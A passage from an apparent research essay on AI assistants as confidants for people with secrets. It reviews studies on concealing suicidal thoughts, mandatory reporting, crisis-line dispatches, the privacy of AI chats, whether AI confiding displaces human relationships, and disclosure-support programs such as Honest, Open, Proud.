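For frequent users, an AI is closer to the old helpline model than to the one Pirkis and colleagues propose, because it is available without limit and sets no goals unless asked. Capping conversations would be a poor remedy for someone with nobody else to talk to, and they could open another chatbot in seconds. The assigned worker is a better model. If a man has written about the same suicidal thoughts every night for a month, an assistant with a memory can point that out, ask what has changed, and ask whether he still wants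 nobody else to know. An assistant without a memory will respond as if he were writing for the first time.

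## What breaking confidentiality does, and how private an AI chat is

An assistant can remind a user of what they wrote last month only if a company has stored it, and other people may be able to read the stored text. Users who know this may write less. Research on therapy clients, reporting laws and crisis lines shows how people behave when they think a listener might pass on what they say.

### What people hold back

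In *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, which they expected even if they mentioned only mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

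The study grew out of Blanchard's dissertation, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (2017), which covers 107 such clients. Some feared having their medication changed, upsetting their families, or damaging their careers. Some wanted to keep suicide as an option, and no promise about hospitalization would address that. Many asked for an explanation of how likely a hospital stay was. Only a quarter thought hiding their suicidal thoughts had slowed their therapy. The sample mixes mild and severe cases in unknown proportions and includes few men.

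In larger studies, the most common reasons people gave for hiding something from a clinician were feelings. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures* (2019) drew on two online samples totalling about 4,500 adults. Among participants who had hidden abuse, depression, suicidal thoughts or sexual assault from a clinician, over 70% in each sample said they were embarrassed, and more than half did not want to be judged or lectured. Those figures combine four subjects, of which suicidal thoughts are the most likely to lead to a locked ward. But *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) also found that painful inner experiences were the most common reason among people in 12 countries who had hidden suicidal thoughts. The share who had hidden them ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. Fear of hospital may therefore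 matter more in some health systems than in others.

People also keep quiet because they don't know the confidentiality rules. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (2026) held back from a university counsellor because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her." The student had moved from another state and wasn't sure what the new state's reporting laws were. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of young Australians in treatment, about a quarter cited doubts about confidentiality as a reason for not telling their clinician.

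Most people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 studies covering more than a million people and estimated that 45.9% had told someone. The studies differed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 12% to 82%. In Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don't tell anyone*, Hallford gives a figure of 38% for thoughts within the past month. In the meta-analysis, disclosure was rarer in speech than in writing online, which fits the experience of people who can type to a chatbot what they can't say aloud. It was also rarer among those who had died by suicide than in community samples, though some of the dead may have told someone who never came forward. The meta-analysis can't show how much of this silence comes from fear of being reported.

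### What reporting laws do

Research on mandatory reporting laws provides more direct evidence on that fear. In the United States, these laws require many professionals to tell the authorities about certain kinds of violence or abuse. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy et al., 2020) analysed survey answers from 2,462 survivors, collected with the National Domestic Violence Hotline.

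Thirty-five percent of respondents had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared the person would have to report it. Of the 718 who gave details, almost 29% had avoided a relative or friend and 27.5% a health professional. Reporting laws mostly bind professionals, so the relatives and friends probably had no duty to report anything. Nearly one in five had turned to nobody. They feared that their partner would go to jail and come back angrier, that they would lose his income, or that the state would take their children.

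Of the 341 survivors whom a listener had warned about a duty to report, 60.7% changed what they said. About a third of those who did so left things out or misrepresented them, and more than a fifth stopped seeking help, either from that listener or altogether. A few (2.5%) told everything because they wanted a report.

The survivors were reacting to the duty to report, so these figures aren't a reason to withhold a warning. Without one, survivors would have discovered the duty only when the police or a social worker arrived. About 8% of all respondents had been through a report. Of these, 51.2% said it made things much worse and 1.8% much better.

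People whose troubles ended after a report have less reason to contact a hotline, so the survey probably missed some of the successes. The researchers also disclose that they have witnessed harm from state interventions. *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, a systematic review, found little research on the subject and a moderate to high degree of bias in what exists. Evidence about partner violence also applies only imperfectly to suicide. A report about a violent partner gives him someone to punish, but a report about a suicidal person doesn't necessarily create that danger unless it also reveals the secret behind the despair.

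### How often crisis lines send help without consent

Crisis lines use the term "active rescue" for sending emergency services to someone in danger of suicide, if necessary without consent. Under the American 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. A caller is at "imminent risk" if staff believe the caller is likely to die or suffer serious harm very soon unless someone acts. Even then, counsellors must first try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe. They may send emergency services against the caller's wishes only as a last resort. Under the guidance, a supervisor should review every dispatch afterwards and consider whether something less invasive would have worked.

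988 counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is, but CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reports that in rare cases they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the call. Police may therefore come to a caller who hasn't given a name.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives the fullest figures. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs 988. In nearly two million calls between late 2019 and 2023, mostly before the line adopted its three-digit number, centres sent emergency services on 2.0%. They did so without the caller's agreement on 16,402 calls, or about one in 120. Among callers whom staff judged to be at imminent risk, the rate of sending help without agreement was about one in four.

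Someone having a lonely evening is therefore much less likely to have emergency services sent to them than someone who means to die tonight. The odds also depend on which service answers. In a 2007 sample of calls to four centres, the share that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. In *Analysis of veterans crisis line data*, Britton, Bohnert and colleagues report that the Veterans Crisis Line sent emergency services after 4.0% of its 1.4 million contacts in 2019 and 2020.

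Trans Lifeline argues that 988's 2% figure is too low. Its report *The Problem With 988* (2024) cites data from 21 states in which an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch, with 17.3% in the highest state. But the median state reported 2.0%, and the data include crisis lines outside 988 and don't separate visits that callers wanted from visits they refused. Trans Lifeline's complaint about secrecy is stronger. In 2022 and 2023 it sent freedom of information requests to the federal agency that oversees 988, and the agency's reply in July 2024 contained nothing about emergency interventions. Drapeau's paper has since supplied some of the numbers, but they don't cover what happened to people after help arrived.

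### Lives saved and trust lost

The case for active rescue is clearest when a suicide attempt has already begun. Mishara's team heard 33 calls of this kind while monitoring American crisis centres. Helpers sent emergency services in six and did not attempt a rescue in ten. In eight others, the caller changed their mind. According to Drapeau, this weak response led the national network to write its rules on imminent risk.

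Gould, Lake and colleagues later studied 491 imminent-risk calls from 2012. Helpers worked with the caller on staying safe in 76.4% of them and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%. When a suicide attempt was under way, helpers sent emergency services about three-quarters of the time, which very probably saved some of those callers' lives.

The number is unknown. FindATrial's *How Veterans Crisis Line calls lead to emergency 911 dispatches* describes a planned study that will compare suicide deaths over a year among veterans who did and did not receive a dispatch. The comparison will be hard to interpret because responders send help to the people in most danger.

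The loss of trust is just as poorly measured. *Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025) reports interviews with 40 veterans to whom the crisis line had sent emergency services. The veterans said the contact may have saved their lives, but they also described hostile police and a loss of control that may have kept them from contacting the line again. The interviews could not include people who died, and they probably missed those who now avoid anyone connected with the line.

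Many people who have never called are worried too. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police and 40% that they would have to go to the hospital. CBS News puts the share at about one in five, perhaps because it counted only stronger worries. A worried person may still call, and nobody has counted the people who died without calling because they feared a rescue.

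Whether an assistant should send help depends on two unknown numbers: how many people would confide in it under each policy, and what share of them it would save. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with a plan to die would tell an assistant that never alerts anyone, while only 40 would tell one that does. The second assistant would have to save one and a half times as large a share of the people who confide in it to save as many lives. It could easily do that if an ambulance or a worried sister helps far more than conversation does, but not if conversation alone keeps most people alive through the night. These figures are invented, but anyone who favours either policy is implicitly guessing at the real ones.

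### Who can read an AI chat

Most people who confide in an assistant are sending their messages to a company's computers. AI companies often keep conversations to train new versions of their products, according to a Washington Post report carried by Newsday. DuckDuckGo, which sells a competing service, says that most chatbots train on chats unless the user opts out. It also says that staff can review chats and that an employer can open those in a work account. Free accounts often have weaker protection than paid ones.

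In 2025, Google warned Gemini users in its privacy notice not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The same year, Anthropic began keeping the chats of Claude users who allow training on them for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who don't. One setting determines which period applies to a confession, and the user may have clicked past it in a hurry.

Police can also obtain chats. Newsday reports that law enforcement agencies have begun to request them in investigations. Companies may contact the police on their own initiative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers could refer threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. A company can change such a policy at any time, so an assistant shouldn't describe it from memory.

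Lawsuits expose conversations too. The woman who hides her drinking from her husband might write about it to an assistant for a year and then face him in a custody case, where his lawyer could ask for the chats. Deleting them doesn't always help. For several months in 2025, the court in The New York Times's copyright suit required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, even though those users had nothing to do with the dispute.

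If she had told a psychotherapist instead, she could usually have kept the conversation out of court by claiming a legal privilege. The US Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal cases in 1996. It has exceptions, but no general equivalent covers chatbots. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect what a criminal defendant had written to Claude about his case, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. A user who treats an assistant as a therapist would face the same problem. American health privacy law doesn't provide general protection either, since it mainly binds health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them.

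Leaving out their name protects users less than it seems to. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026), one AI played 240 users whose backgrounds came from a national health survey, and another played a supportive chatbot. The simulated users had instructions to treat personal details as private. A third AI then tried to work out 21 facts about each user, such as age, occupation, region and severity of depression.

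An AI could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile from a single conversation. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health, and short conversations were not clearly safer than long ones. Real people may be more guarded than an AI playing a user, and knowing someone's age and region doesn't identify them. But a colleague or relative who came across the text would need much less information to identify the user, and the AI company usually has the user's email address.

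### What users believe

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. Participants wrongly believed that the rules binding licensed therapists also protected what they told the chatbot, and they took its apparently human empathy as a sign of human accountability. They also tended to undervalue emotional disclosures compared with financial or location data, a pattern the researchers call "intangible vulnerability." A person who guards their bank account number might still describe an affair to a chatbot in detail.

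The interviews took place in 2024, and 21 people are too few to show how common these beliefs are. DuckDuckGo's survey gives a rough idea. Only 25% of respondents knew that authorities can subpoena AI chats, and 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The survey asked about six such facts, and 43% knew none of them. The sample included people who don't use AI and so have less reason to know.

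People can distrust an AI chat's privacy without knowing the details. Fewer than a third of the Elon respondents had much trust that their chats were private, yet many told AI things they hid from people. Some may have decided that an unknown employee learning their secret mattered less than their mother or boss finding out. That is reasonable for a secret like hair loss, but less so for someone who has broken the law or may end up in court.

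A user's prompt can strengthen the false impression that an AI chat is private. Sophie Rottenberg instructed ChatGPT, in its role as Harry, to keep everything private. Her instructions could affect what the chatbot wrote, but not what OpenAI stored or who could open her laptop.

### What to tell the user, and when

An assistant can't promise that "this stays between us", because it doesn't control the servers, staff or courts involved. The promise may also encourage reliance, since the Carnegie Mellon survey found a link between the two. "I won't tell anyone" is little better. Even if the assistant can't call the user's mother, the user will probably take the sentence to mean that nobody else can find out.

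The opposite mistake is to answer a first mention of suicidal thoughts with a paragraph about data retention, model training and subpoenas, even if it is all true. The survivors in Lippy and colleagues' study often said less after a listener warned them of a duty to report, and a frightened user may take a long privacy warning as a hint to stop talking. The comparison is loose, because most AI chats lead to no report. Researchers need to test how privacy warnings of different lengths affect suicidal users.

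In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (2025), clinicians who treat military clients describe a middle course. They tell clients that suicidal thoughts don't necessarily lead to hospital, explain what would, and assure them that they would discuss it together first. Many of Blanchard's participants asked for something similar. This approach is based on the clinicians' own experience, not on a comparison of different wordings.

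An assistant could write something similar: "I can't promise complete privacy. The company stores our chats, and its staff or a court can sometimes read them. Having thoughts of suicide doesn't by itself mean that someone will call the police. Do you want to tell me what's been happening?" The sentence about the police has to be true of the product and of that user's account, which may have a trusted contact or a linked parent, so the developer has to give the assistant current facts about alerts and reviews. Without them, the assistant should leave that sentence out and say that it doesn't know.

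The timing of a privacy warning matters as much as its wording. The best moment is probably when a user signals that a secret is coming, for example by writing "I've never told anyone this," because they can still decide how much to say. A notice at sign-up reaches people before they have anything to hide, and most will have forgotten it a year later. If a warning appeared at the start of every chat, people would soon scroll past it. The warning needs only one or two sentences, with more if the user asks.

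What an assistant says about privacy should depend on the secret. Someone embarrassed about a rash hardly needs to hear about subpoenas. If a user is about to describe a crime or is going through a divorce, the assistant should tell them that a court might obtain the chat and that a conversation with a lawyer has better protection. If someone may already have begun a suicide attempt, the assistant should ask about that and help them get emergency care before it mentions privacy.

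At a minimum, honesty requires the assistant never to promise secrecy and to answer truthfully when the user asks who can read the chat. It should also correct a false belief the user is plainly relying on. If a man writes that he can admit something here because patient confidentiality covers it, an assistant that carries on without comment is taking advantage of his mistake. If the product can alert another person, users should be able to find this out before they confide, as callers to a good helpline can.

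### When someone else reads the phone

For many people with a secret, someone looking through their phone or laptop is a more immediate risk than a company employee or a court reading their chats. Rottenberg's family learned what she had told ChatGPT because her best friend looked through her laptop.

A woman might ask an assistant how to leave a boyfriend who frightens her and checks her phone. He may see the conversation in the list of past chats, in a notification, or on a tablet that uses the same account. If the assistant has a memory, he could open a new chat to ask for a recipe and get a reply that mentions the refuge she asked about. The assistant can't tell which of them is typing. Turning off the use of her chats for training, which privacy guides often recommend, wouldn't prevent any of this.

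Domestic violence services already address device monitoring briefly. The page for the National LGBTQ Domestic Violence Capacity Building Learning Center's *There's No One I Can Trust* opens with a notice that internet activity can be tracked. It offers safety tips and a phone number to anyone who thinks "someone is monitoring this device," and readers don't have to explain their situation first.

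An assistant can do the same by asking, "Could anyone else open this phone or this account?" It should ask early, because whatever she types next may still be on the screen when he picks up the phone. If she says yes, the safest advice is usually to continue on a device he never touches, such as one at a library or a friend's house, and to use an account he doesn't know about.

Deleting the chat may not remove what the assistant's memory has saved, and a man who checks her phone every evening may notice that a conversation is missing. A temporary chat, which some assistants offer, stays out of the history, but software that records the screen can still capture it. Calling a helpline can leave its number in the call log. A domestic abuse adviser can help her weigh these risks, and the assistant can help her work out how to reach one without using her own phone.

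## Does an AI confidant take the place of people?

A man who writes to an assistant every night about his drinking might see less of his friends, see them as often but tell them less, or live as he did before. Either of the first two would be substitution if the AI is the reason. To detect substitution, researchers need to know what he would have done without the AI. If he would have rung his brother, he has missed a conversation with someone who could visit him, but if he would have lain awake and told nobody, he has lost nothing so far.

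He could still lose out later if the relief eases the pressure that would eventually have made him talk. Suppose that without an assistant he has a 10% chance each month of telling his brother, and that confiding in the AI halves it. After one month the difference is only five percentage points, but after a year the chance that his brother knows is 46% instead of 72%. An assistant that helped him prepare might instead raise the monthly chance to 15%, and the chance after a year to 86%. These rates are guesses, but if the effect builds up in this way, a trial lasting a few weeks can miss most of a loss or a gain.

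There is a little evidence on how long the relief lasts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, but the benefit did not build up over a week of daily use. If the burden of a secret behaves like loneliness, it comes back, and the man still has a reason to ring his brother, though opening the chat again is easier.

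### Five minutes with a stranger or an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Yaoxi Shi and colleagues, comes closest to showing how one conversation affects whom people choose to talk to next. In three studies, 1,951 people recalled an emotional experience from the past month, then said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI.

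One study ended there. In the other two, the researchers randomly assigned each person a partner, regardless of their choice, and told them whether it was a human or an AI. The pair then texted for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers gave the AI and the human listeners the same instructions, which were to be supportive and empathetic.

Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again. In the human group, 258 of 415 people (62%) had initially wanted an AI, and that share fell by nearly 17 points. In the AI group, 358 of 529 (68%) had initially wanted an AI, and that share rose by only about two points, which suggests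 that five minutes with an AI did little to draw people away from other people.

These totals don't show that people switched in both directions. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human. The two groups also started a few points apart, possibly because the researchers had to exclude many more conversations between humans, where partners dropped out or wrote too little.

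People found human strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. The effect size (d) was 1.02, meaning the average improvement was about as large as the typical spread in changes between people. The AI was also less judgmental than expected, by about half a point. The AI gave better emotional support than people had predicted, but the strangers did not. People who had asked for a human rated the support 0.69 points lower than they had expected.

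A user who fears judgment may therefore learn from a stranger what an AI can't teach, that a person can hear the story without contempt. This fits what Kardas and colleagues found about strangers, but it applies less well to parents or employers. The human listeners in Shi and colleagues' studies didn't know the participants and would never meet them, and the researchers had described the conversations as anonymous and confidential. Participants also chose the topic, which could be a happy event. None of the studies selected people for having a secret. Saying on a form that you would talk to a stranger is also easier than doing it.

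### A month of talking to ChatGPT

In a fourth study, run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting change. They analysed data from 981 people who had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both an AI and a human.

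| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: start | AI: end | Would choose a human: start | Human: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Since everyone used ChatGPT, the best comparison is between the personal and non-personal groups. The share who would choose a human fell about nine percentage points more in the personal group. That is a real shift for five minutes a day, and random assignment makes it likely that the personal conversations caused it. But the shift is limited, since nearly three-quarters of that group would still choose a human. In the open-ended group, which is closest to ordinary use, the fall was not reliably larger than in the non-personal group.

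People whose preferences moved furthest towards AI tended to share more problems with ChatGPT and to receive more empathy, validation and suggestions of support resources from it. ChatGPT presumably suggested more resources to users with more problems, so this correlation doesn't show that the suggestions made users less inclined to turn to other people. The same caveat applies to the finding on empathy.

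*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports other results from the same 981 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. Over the four weeks, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole sample. No group went without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

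The personal group ended up slightly lonelier than the open-ended group, but was less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed less problematic use. Fang and colleagues did not find a difference in how much the two groups socialised, so the people whose stated preference for a human fell most weren't clearly spending less time with people. Either a change of preference takes longer than a month to affect behaviour, or people who say they would choose an AI still see their friends.

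Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less at the end of the study, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. For example, a breakup in the second week could have left someone lonelier, going out less and with more time for ChatGPT.

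The study also began with 2,539 people, but more than half dropped out, skipped tasks or surveys, or failed another requirement. The topics were mild. One of the personal prompts was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life," which a person can answer every day for a month without mentioning anything they hide.

### Trials with a comparison group

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion app Replika or, as a control group, to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, a measure that covers things like feeling that you belong in your community.

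Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. This measure included both helpful and harmful effects, so the result doesn't show that treating a chatbot as a person damages friendships. The trial is good evidence against a large, rapid effect in ordinary adults, though a study of this size could miss a small one. It provides very little evidence about secrets, because its main measures covered loneliness, social health and relationships, not what participants told other people.

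In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot for social and emotional purposes for ten minutes a day. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. After five weeks, hardly anyone in either group agreed that AI had become a main source of social interaction and reduced their time with friends and family (the averages were 1.34 and 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 5). But 32.6% of those asked to use AI daily said they used it as a primary source of mental health and emotional support, compared with 8.3% of the others.

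The researchers had told the active group to use AI in roughly this way, which must explain part of the gap. Most of the researchers also worked for Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Still, the two answers together suggest that people can see their friends as often as before but take their troubles to an AI instead, a substitution that most studies of social contact would overlook. One participant became attached to ChatGPT because of it "knowing so much about me that others, even my close friends, do not". The Elon respondent with bipolar disorder might look sociable in a survey that counted hours with other people.

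Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, come closest to the comparison needed to tell whether AI replaces people, because they took AI away from people who already used it. They paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

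The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had more in-person contact with people. They also spent more time socialising, but the average difference was not statistically significant, though it grew over the two weeks. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended, though 76% of them answered that follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Giving up AI had no detectable effect on their mood or general well-being.

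Almost none of this was about confiding. Only 3.2% of participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, and most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. When asked how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of the two-week group described little or no change, and 7.7% mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked an AI, often by asking a friend or colleague a question. A woman who asks a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet during two weeks without ChatGPT won't necessarily tell him about her drinking.

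The small contacts could still matter to her. If she talks to her colleague more often, he has more chances to notice that something is wrong, and she has more chances to find out whether he is kind. An assistant could therefore make her secret less likely to come out, even if she never confides in it. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure this. Participants also knew they had given something up, which may have affected their reports. The study excluded anyone unwilling to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out some of the people who rely on it most, including those who tell it what they tell nobody else.

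### Why people who confide more often look worse off

Studies of existing users have found less encouraging results than the trials. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who told the chatbots more about themselves.

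That last result appeared when the researchers identified companionship by people's stated main purpose, but not when they used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot. In the survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively also had higher well-being overall.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship and told them more. This is self-selection, and if lonely people choose AI companions, users will be lonelier than non-users before the chatbots have any effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots and confide in them, rather than result from doing so. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether frequent helpline callers are lonely because they call.

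A secret makes self-selection harder to rule out. A man who hides his drinking may feel bad because he drinks, avoid his friends so that they won't notice, and tell a chatbot because he can't tell them. A survey would show that he confides in AI, sees few people and is unhappy, even if the chatbot had changed nothing. Comparing him with someone who has equally few friends doesn't solve this unless the other person is hiding something similar.

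Asking users to share their chats can introduce selection bias again. In the survey, 237 people donated theirs, and suicidal thoughts were among the main topics of the most revealing conversations. The supplement to the published version of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* shows that donors had lower well-being than those who declined and disclosed more to chatbots. The donated chats may therefore make users look more troubled than they typically are. But people with a serious secret have an obvious reason not to donate.

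Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were confiding more in chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the team measured all three in that same survey, so any of them could have come first. How much people had confided at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

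People who had confided more at the start also did not go on to use the chatbots more intensively, and they were no more likely to keep using them. This is weak evidence against the idea that telling a chatbot personal things leads people to use it more. The evidence would be stronger if the study had not lost nearly two-thirds of its sample.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to account for selection using Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first took part in Replika forums. They then checked whether these users' language had changed more than that of similar Reddit users who discussed assistants such as ChatGPT, discussed voice assistants, or never posted about AI. This is a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial without assigning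 people to groups.

Replika users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also about grief and about other people. Matching on earlier posts removes differences that show up in those posts, but not the effects of a bereavement or break-up that happened just before someone downloaded the app. The date when someone started using Replika is also uncertain, because they may use it for months before posting about it.

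More posts about suicide may mean that people felt worse, but a more hopeful reading is that they had started to say what they used to hide. Someone who writes about suicidal thoughts on Reddit is telling other people, even if they are strangers who don't know the writer's name. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. The apps gave some people a place to rehearse social situations, but over-reliance and withdrawal from other people were risks.

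Researchers can also mistake secrecy for a symptom. A year after the five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed up with 114 of its participants in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, for whatever reason, had more problematic use, and this had more to do with using AI to manage their feelings than with how often they used it. The researchers adapted a questionnaire that treats hiding one's AI use as one sign of a problem. But hiding it is sensible for a gay teenager whose parents check his phone, so scores like these could make users with secrets look addicted when they are being careful.

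### What a trial of people with secrets would measure

None of these trials recruited people because they were hiding something. In the trial by Chandra and colleagues, repeated reminders that researchers could read the chats discouraged participants from confiding secrets. De Freitas also considers the evidence on substitution too weak, and notes that two of the strongest studies, including the 28-day trial, had no comparison group without AI.

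A better trial would recruit people who have a secret they have told nobody, or nobody close to them. Participants could tick a broad category, as in Slepian's studies, and then answer questions about "the secret" without revealing it. One group would use an assistant that listens without steering them, another would use one that helps them prepare to tell someone, and a third would go without AI. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the assistant's approach matters. Researchers would need the third group to tell whether either assistant takes the place of people.

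The main outcome would be whether participants told another person. The researchers would also need to ask whom they told, how that person reacted, whether the secret spread, and whether participants were still glad months later that they had told someone. Otherwise, a teenager who was thrown out of his home after disclosing his secret would count as a success. The researchers should also measure time with people separately from what participants tell them, because the five-week study suggests that one can change without the other. Asking how often the secret comes to mind would show whether the AI brings lasting relief.

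The trial would have to run for much longer than a month. If confiding in an AI cut the monthly chance of telling someone from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one month. After a year, when the gap had grown to 26 percentage points, about 55 in each group would be enough. If the same share of people dropped out as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, researchers would have to recruit about 150 per group to end up with 55.

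Researchers couldn't ethically assign some people to the group without AI. If someone has a suicide plan and has told only an assistant, taking the assistant away could remove the only thing keeping them going that night. For these people, researchers could compare two kinds of assistant, with trained staff ready to step in and participants told about this from the start. Such a trial could show which assistant more often leads to a conversation with a person, but not what would have happened without an assistant.

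Even the follow-up questions could change the result. Someone who is asked every month whether they have told anyone may start to feel that they should, so every group would need the same questions at the same times.

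## Helping someone decide whether, whom and how much to tell

Even a gentle question about telling someone can sound like advice to do it. A group course called Honest, Open, Proud (HOP) and a booklet called CORAL are meant to help people with mental illness decide about disclosure without pushing them either way. Researchers have tested both in randomised trials.

### Honest, Open, Proud

Patrick Corrigan and colleagues in Chicago developed Honest, Open, Proud (HOP), a group program that helps people with mental illness decide whether to disclose it. Groups of about four to eight people usually meet for two hours a week over three weeks, and the leaders have had a mental illness themselves. Rüsch and Kösters (2021) write in *Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and to decrease stigma's impact* that keeping quiet can be reasonable around people who stigmatize mental illness.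 One group leader uses the term "empowered non-disclosure" for a decision to keep quiet that doesn't come from shame.

In the first session, participants discuss how much the illness is part of who they are and what they might gain by telling anyone. They then weigh the benefits and risks of telling and of keeping quiet in one setting, such as work, and make a provisional decision.

The second session covers five levels of disclosure: people can withdraw from others so that nobody finds out, keep seeing people but tell them nothing, tell certain people certain things, stop hiding the illness from anyone, or actively publicise it. Participants also learn to test a possible listener. For example, a woman might tell a colleague about a television series on someone with a mental illness. If he makes a contemptuous remark, she learns something about his attitude without revealing her own illness.

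In the third session, participants work out how to tell their story, including the worst periods and how they recovered. Newer versions add a fourth session a few weeks later, in which people discuss whom they have told, how it went and whether they have changed their minds.

Rüsch and Kösters combined five trials of HOP, each with between 38 and 205 participants. The trials measured stigma stress, the feeling that stigma will do more harm than a person can cope with. At the end of the course, stigma stress was half a standard deviation lower (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.87) in HOP participants than in people who received only their usual care, mainly because HOP participants felt better able to cope. They also expected slightly less harm, but that change could be due to chance. Three or four weeks later, the difference in stigma stress was 0.40 standard deviations and no longer statistically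 significant. Self-stigma, or applying stereotypes to oneself, was lower by 0.24 standard deviations, and depression had not detectably changed.

In *Real-World Effectiveness of the Peer-Led Honest, Open, Proud Programme for Self-Stigma*, Rüsch, Schulz and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, after randomly assigning 457 German adults to HOP or to usual care alone. On a scale from 5 to 45, self-stigma was 1.83 points lower in the HOP group after six weeks and 1.20 points lower after six months, so the effect was small but lasted. HOP didn't detectably change participants' attitudes to telling family, friends or employers, which fits its aim of not pushing them to disclose.

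But the trial didn't measure whether participants told anyone, or what happened if they did. The control group also had no alternative course, so some of the benefit may have come from meeting people with similar troubles, which an AI can't offer. A user who confides only in an AI is unlikely to join such a group because, as Rüsch and Kösters point out, attending already tells the other members about the illness.

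### CORAL

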